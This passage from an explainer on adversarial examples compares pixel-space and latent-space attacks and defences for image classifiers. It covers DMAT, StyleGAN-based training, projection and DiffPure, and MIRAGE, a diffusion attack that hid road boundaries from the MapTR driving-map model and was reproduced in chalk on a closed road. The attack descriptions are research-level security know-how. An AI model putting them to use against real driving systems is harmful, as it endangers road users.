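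Pixel-space training tended to reduce accuracy. On FONTS, it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier has to learn noise patterns as well as letters. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* gives a theoretical reason to expect the need for more images, by proving that adversarial training in small balls around the data uses samples inefficiently.

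### Both attacks on the same images

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* compared the two kinds of training on more varied images. Its dataset, OM-ImageNet, consists of StyleGAN reconstructions of ImageNet photographs, 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing, so every image has a known latent code. The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers with a pixel budget of 4/255, a latent budget of 0.02, or both. The combined method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), sums the two training losses.

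The table gives each classifier's accuracy. Both test attacks took 50 steps.

| Training | No attack | Pixel-space attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel-space, 5 steps | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent-space, 1 step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent-space, 5 steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both (DMAT), 5 steps each | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

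Neither kind of training protected well against the other attack. Pixel-space training raised accuracy under the latent-space attack from 0.26% to 7.23%, while latent-space training left accuracy under the pixel-space attack at or below 0.25%. Pixel-space training probably helped more because a pixel budget allows small changes in every direction, including a few along the manifold, while latent-space training never includes a step straight off the manifold.

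DMAT kept nearly all the pixel robustness and improved accuracy on unattacked images, but lost about a quarter of the robustness that latent-space training alone had achieved. The latent-space attack could still fool the resulting classifier on almost four images in five.

These results also suggest that on-manifold robustness and accuracy are different properties. Pixel-space training made the classifier slightly less accurate than ordinary training did, but more robust on the manifold. Of the two latent-space versions, the less accurate classifier was more robust. The correlation Stutz and colleagues found may still hold within a single training method, since their experiments varied the amount of data within each method.

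### What the reviewers doubted

OM-ImageNet is useful because its manifold is known, but real photographs don't come with latent codes. A conference reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* called knowing the manifold a strong assumption and asked how anyone could use the method on a standard dataset. The reviewer thought a fair test would compare DMAT on reconstructed images with pixel-space training on the original photographs, but the paper trained both on reconstructions.

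Another reviewer asked whether the latent-space attack might partly exploit strange behaviour in the generator, which a classifier shouldn't have to withstand. The worry is reasonable because *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* uses StyleGAN's extended latent space, W+, which contains codes that StyleGAN itself would never compute. The paper's meta-reviewer praised the dataset but did not believe that the defence works.

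The paper tested the finished classifiers on the original photographs and on attacks that none of them had trained against. The table shows how many percentage points DMAT gained or lost compared with pixel-space training.

| Test | StyleGAN reconstructions | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | +4.7 | +3.6 |
| Pixel-space attack used in training | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Fog | +12.0 | +13.0 |
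| Snow | +4.8 | +4.7 |
| Elastic warping | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Gabor (patterned noise) | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| JPEG (changes to compressed data) | +4.1 | +4.3 |
| Pixel noise limited by total length | +9.4 | +8.7 |

The first reviewer considered DMAT's advantage much less clear on photographs, and the published figures only partly support this. DMAT falls further behind on the pixel-space attack and also trails on Gabor noise, but its other gains are about as large as before. A harder objection to answer is that DMAT trains on two kinds of attack, while the competing method trains on one. The same reviewer asked whether any second kind, such as rotations, would have helped as much, and the paper doesn't test this.

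### Training on generated images

Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial ones generated with StyleGAN. For scene recognition, accuracy on unattacked images rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, and accuracy on new examples from the same attack reached 78.4%. A classifier trained on pixel-space attacks scored 6.3% on those examples and 81.2% on unattacked images.

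Their classifier also kept 39.4% accuracy under a pixel-space attack, compared with 56.7% for the classifier trained on such attacks. On OM-ImageNet, by contrast, latent-space training gave practically no protection against pixel noise. The results probably differ because Poursaeed and colleagues also alter StyleGAN's noise inputs, which can change an image almost pixel by pixel, so their training images would have included something close to pixel noise. The two papers also used different datasets and attack settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

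The quality of the generated images also seems to matter. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on examples from the 2018 GAN attack by Song and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary digits and faces fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. They attribute the loss partly to poor image quality. In their own training, they discarded any example that needed more than ten steps to fool the classifier, to exclude unrealistic pictures.

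Mathematical guarantees against pixel changes don't protect against attacks made with a generator either, as Song and colleagues had shown with digits. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier whose guarantee covers any perturbation below a certain length. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% on noise edits and 21.7% on style edits. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which doesn't cover changes above that length.

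### Projecting an image back onto the manifold

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and clean its input. The simplest version is the projection defence that Jang and colleagues studied, which turns an incoming image x̃ into

x̂ = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖G(z) − x̃‖.

In the earlier four-pixel example, the generator always gives the two left pixels one value and the two right pixels another. Averaging the two pixels on each side of an image therefore gives the generator's nearest output to that image.

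| | Pixel-space example | Latent-space example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | (0.53, 0.47, 0.51, 0.51) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6) |
| After projection | (0.5, 0.5, 0.51, 0.51) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6) |
| Increase in loss before projection | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Increase in loss after projection | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Projection removes the speckle and 90% of the damage it causes. But the latent-space example is already an image the generator can produce, so projection returns it unchanged.

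In 2018, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa introduced Defense-GAN, an early defence that projected images onto those a GAN can generate. Researchers proposed many ways of cleaning inputs around that time, and Poursaeed and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic defences. Projection can also fail because a generator may reproduce a clean photograph badly or return an image that lies between two classes.

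Speckle no longer helps an attacker who knows about the projection, so the attacker has to change z*, which amounts to a latent-space attack. This is harder if a small pixel budget still applies. Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks needed perturbations about four to six times as long. Without a pixel budget, perfect projection leaves the classifier as vulnerable to latent-space attacks as before. Three of the four reviewers of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* dismissed a test of projection, offered in response to their reviews, because the attack ignored the defence.

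Newer defences use diffusion models. DiffPure adds enough noise to the input to swamp a faint perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The result should be a more typical image with the same content. Such a defence again has little to correct in a latent-space example, though regenerating the image may still disturb details the attack depends on.

### Shadows that mislead a driving map

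Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, tested DiffPure against both kinds of attack. They attacked MapTR, a model that turns pictures from a car's six cameras into a map of road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings. A planner uses the map to choose a path.

MIRAGE, a latent-space attack, encodes the camera pictures and alters the codes. It then adds some noise and runs the last 6 of 20 denoising steps of a diffusion model trained on driving scenes. The model also receives the true road layout, which is meant to stop it from drawing a different road. An optional term in the loss steers the changes towards a text description such as "a wet road surface".

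In 100 scenes, MIRAGE reduced the average number of boundaries MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44. A pixel-space attack with a budget of 0.1 did more damage, but the defences undid much more of it.

| Boundaries detected per scene | Pixel-space attack | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 8.14 | 8.14 |
| After the attack | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| After the attack and JPEG compression | 5.45 | 4.35 |
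| After the attack and median filtering | 7.01 | 5.12 |
| After the attack and DiffPure | 6.99 | 4.97 |

DiffPure restored 80.4% of the detections suppressed by the pixel-space attack, but only 32.6% of those suppressed by MIRAGE. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, did about as well as DiffPure in both cases. Most of DiffPure's benefit here may therefore come from smoothing away noise, which doesn't require a model of real images.

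On-manifold changes didn't always survive purification. Wang and colleagues also used MIRAGE to make MapTR detect about 1.9 nonexistent boundaries per scene, and DiffPure removed roughly three-quarters of them. The researchers suggest that purification smooths away the invented boundary-like features but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real boundaries. They seem to have applied the defences to adversarial images that had already been generated, so an attacker who planned for DiffPure might do better.

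The realism of the scenes is less certain. Two vision-language models judged MIRAGE's images realistic 79.9% and 84.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% for unaltered images and 52.0% and 28.0% for the pixel-space attack. No people rated the images, and the two models agreed only slightly better than chance on individual images. GPT-4o also failed to flag most AdvPP images in SCOOTER, which is another reason to be cautious about these ratings.

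MapTR makes similar mistakes without an attacker. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered samples, although most misses were too minor to affect the planner. Wang and colleagues examined three groups of samples picked for having the worst errors. In two of the groups, the planned path left the road in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 52% when MIRAGE hid boundaries. This fits the view that on-manifold attacks expose ordinary weaknesses, but the attack makes the resulting failures far more frequent.

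Wang and colleagues then copied two of MIRAGE's patterns onto a closed road in chalk and drove over them. MapTR missed a lane divider in one case and detected a nonexistent pedestrian crossing in the other. They don't report driving over arbitrary chalk marks, so it isn't clear how much the particular patterns mattered. One of the defences they propose is to check the map against lidar or radar, which a painted or projected shadow shouldn't affect.
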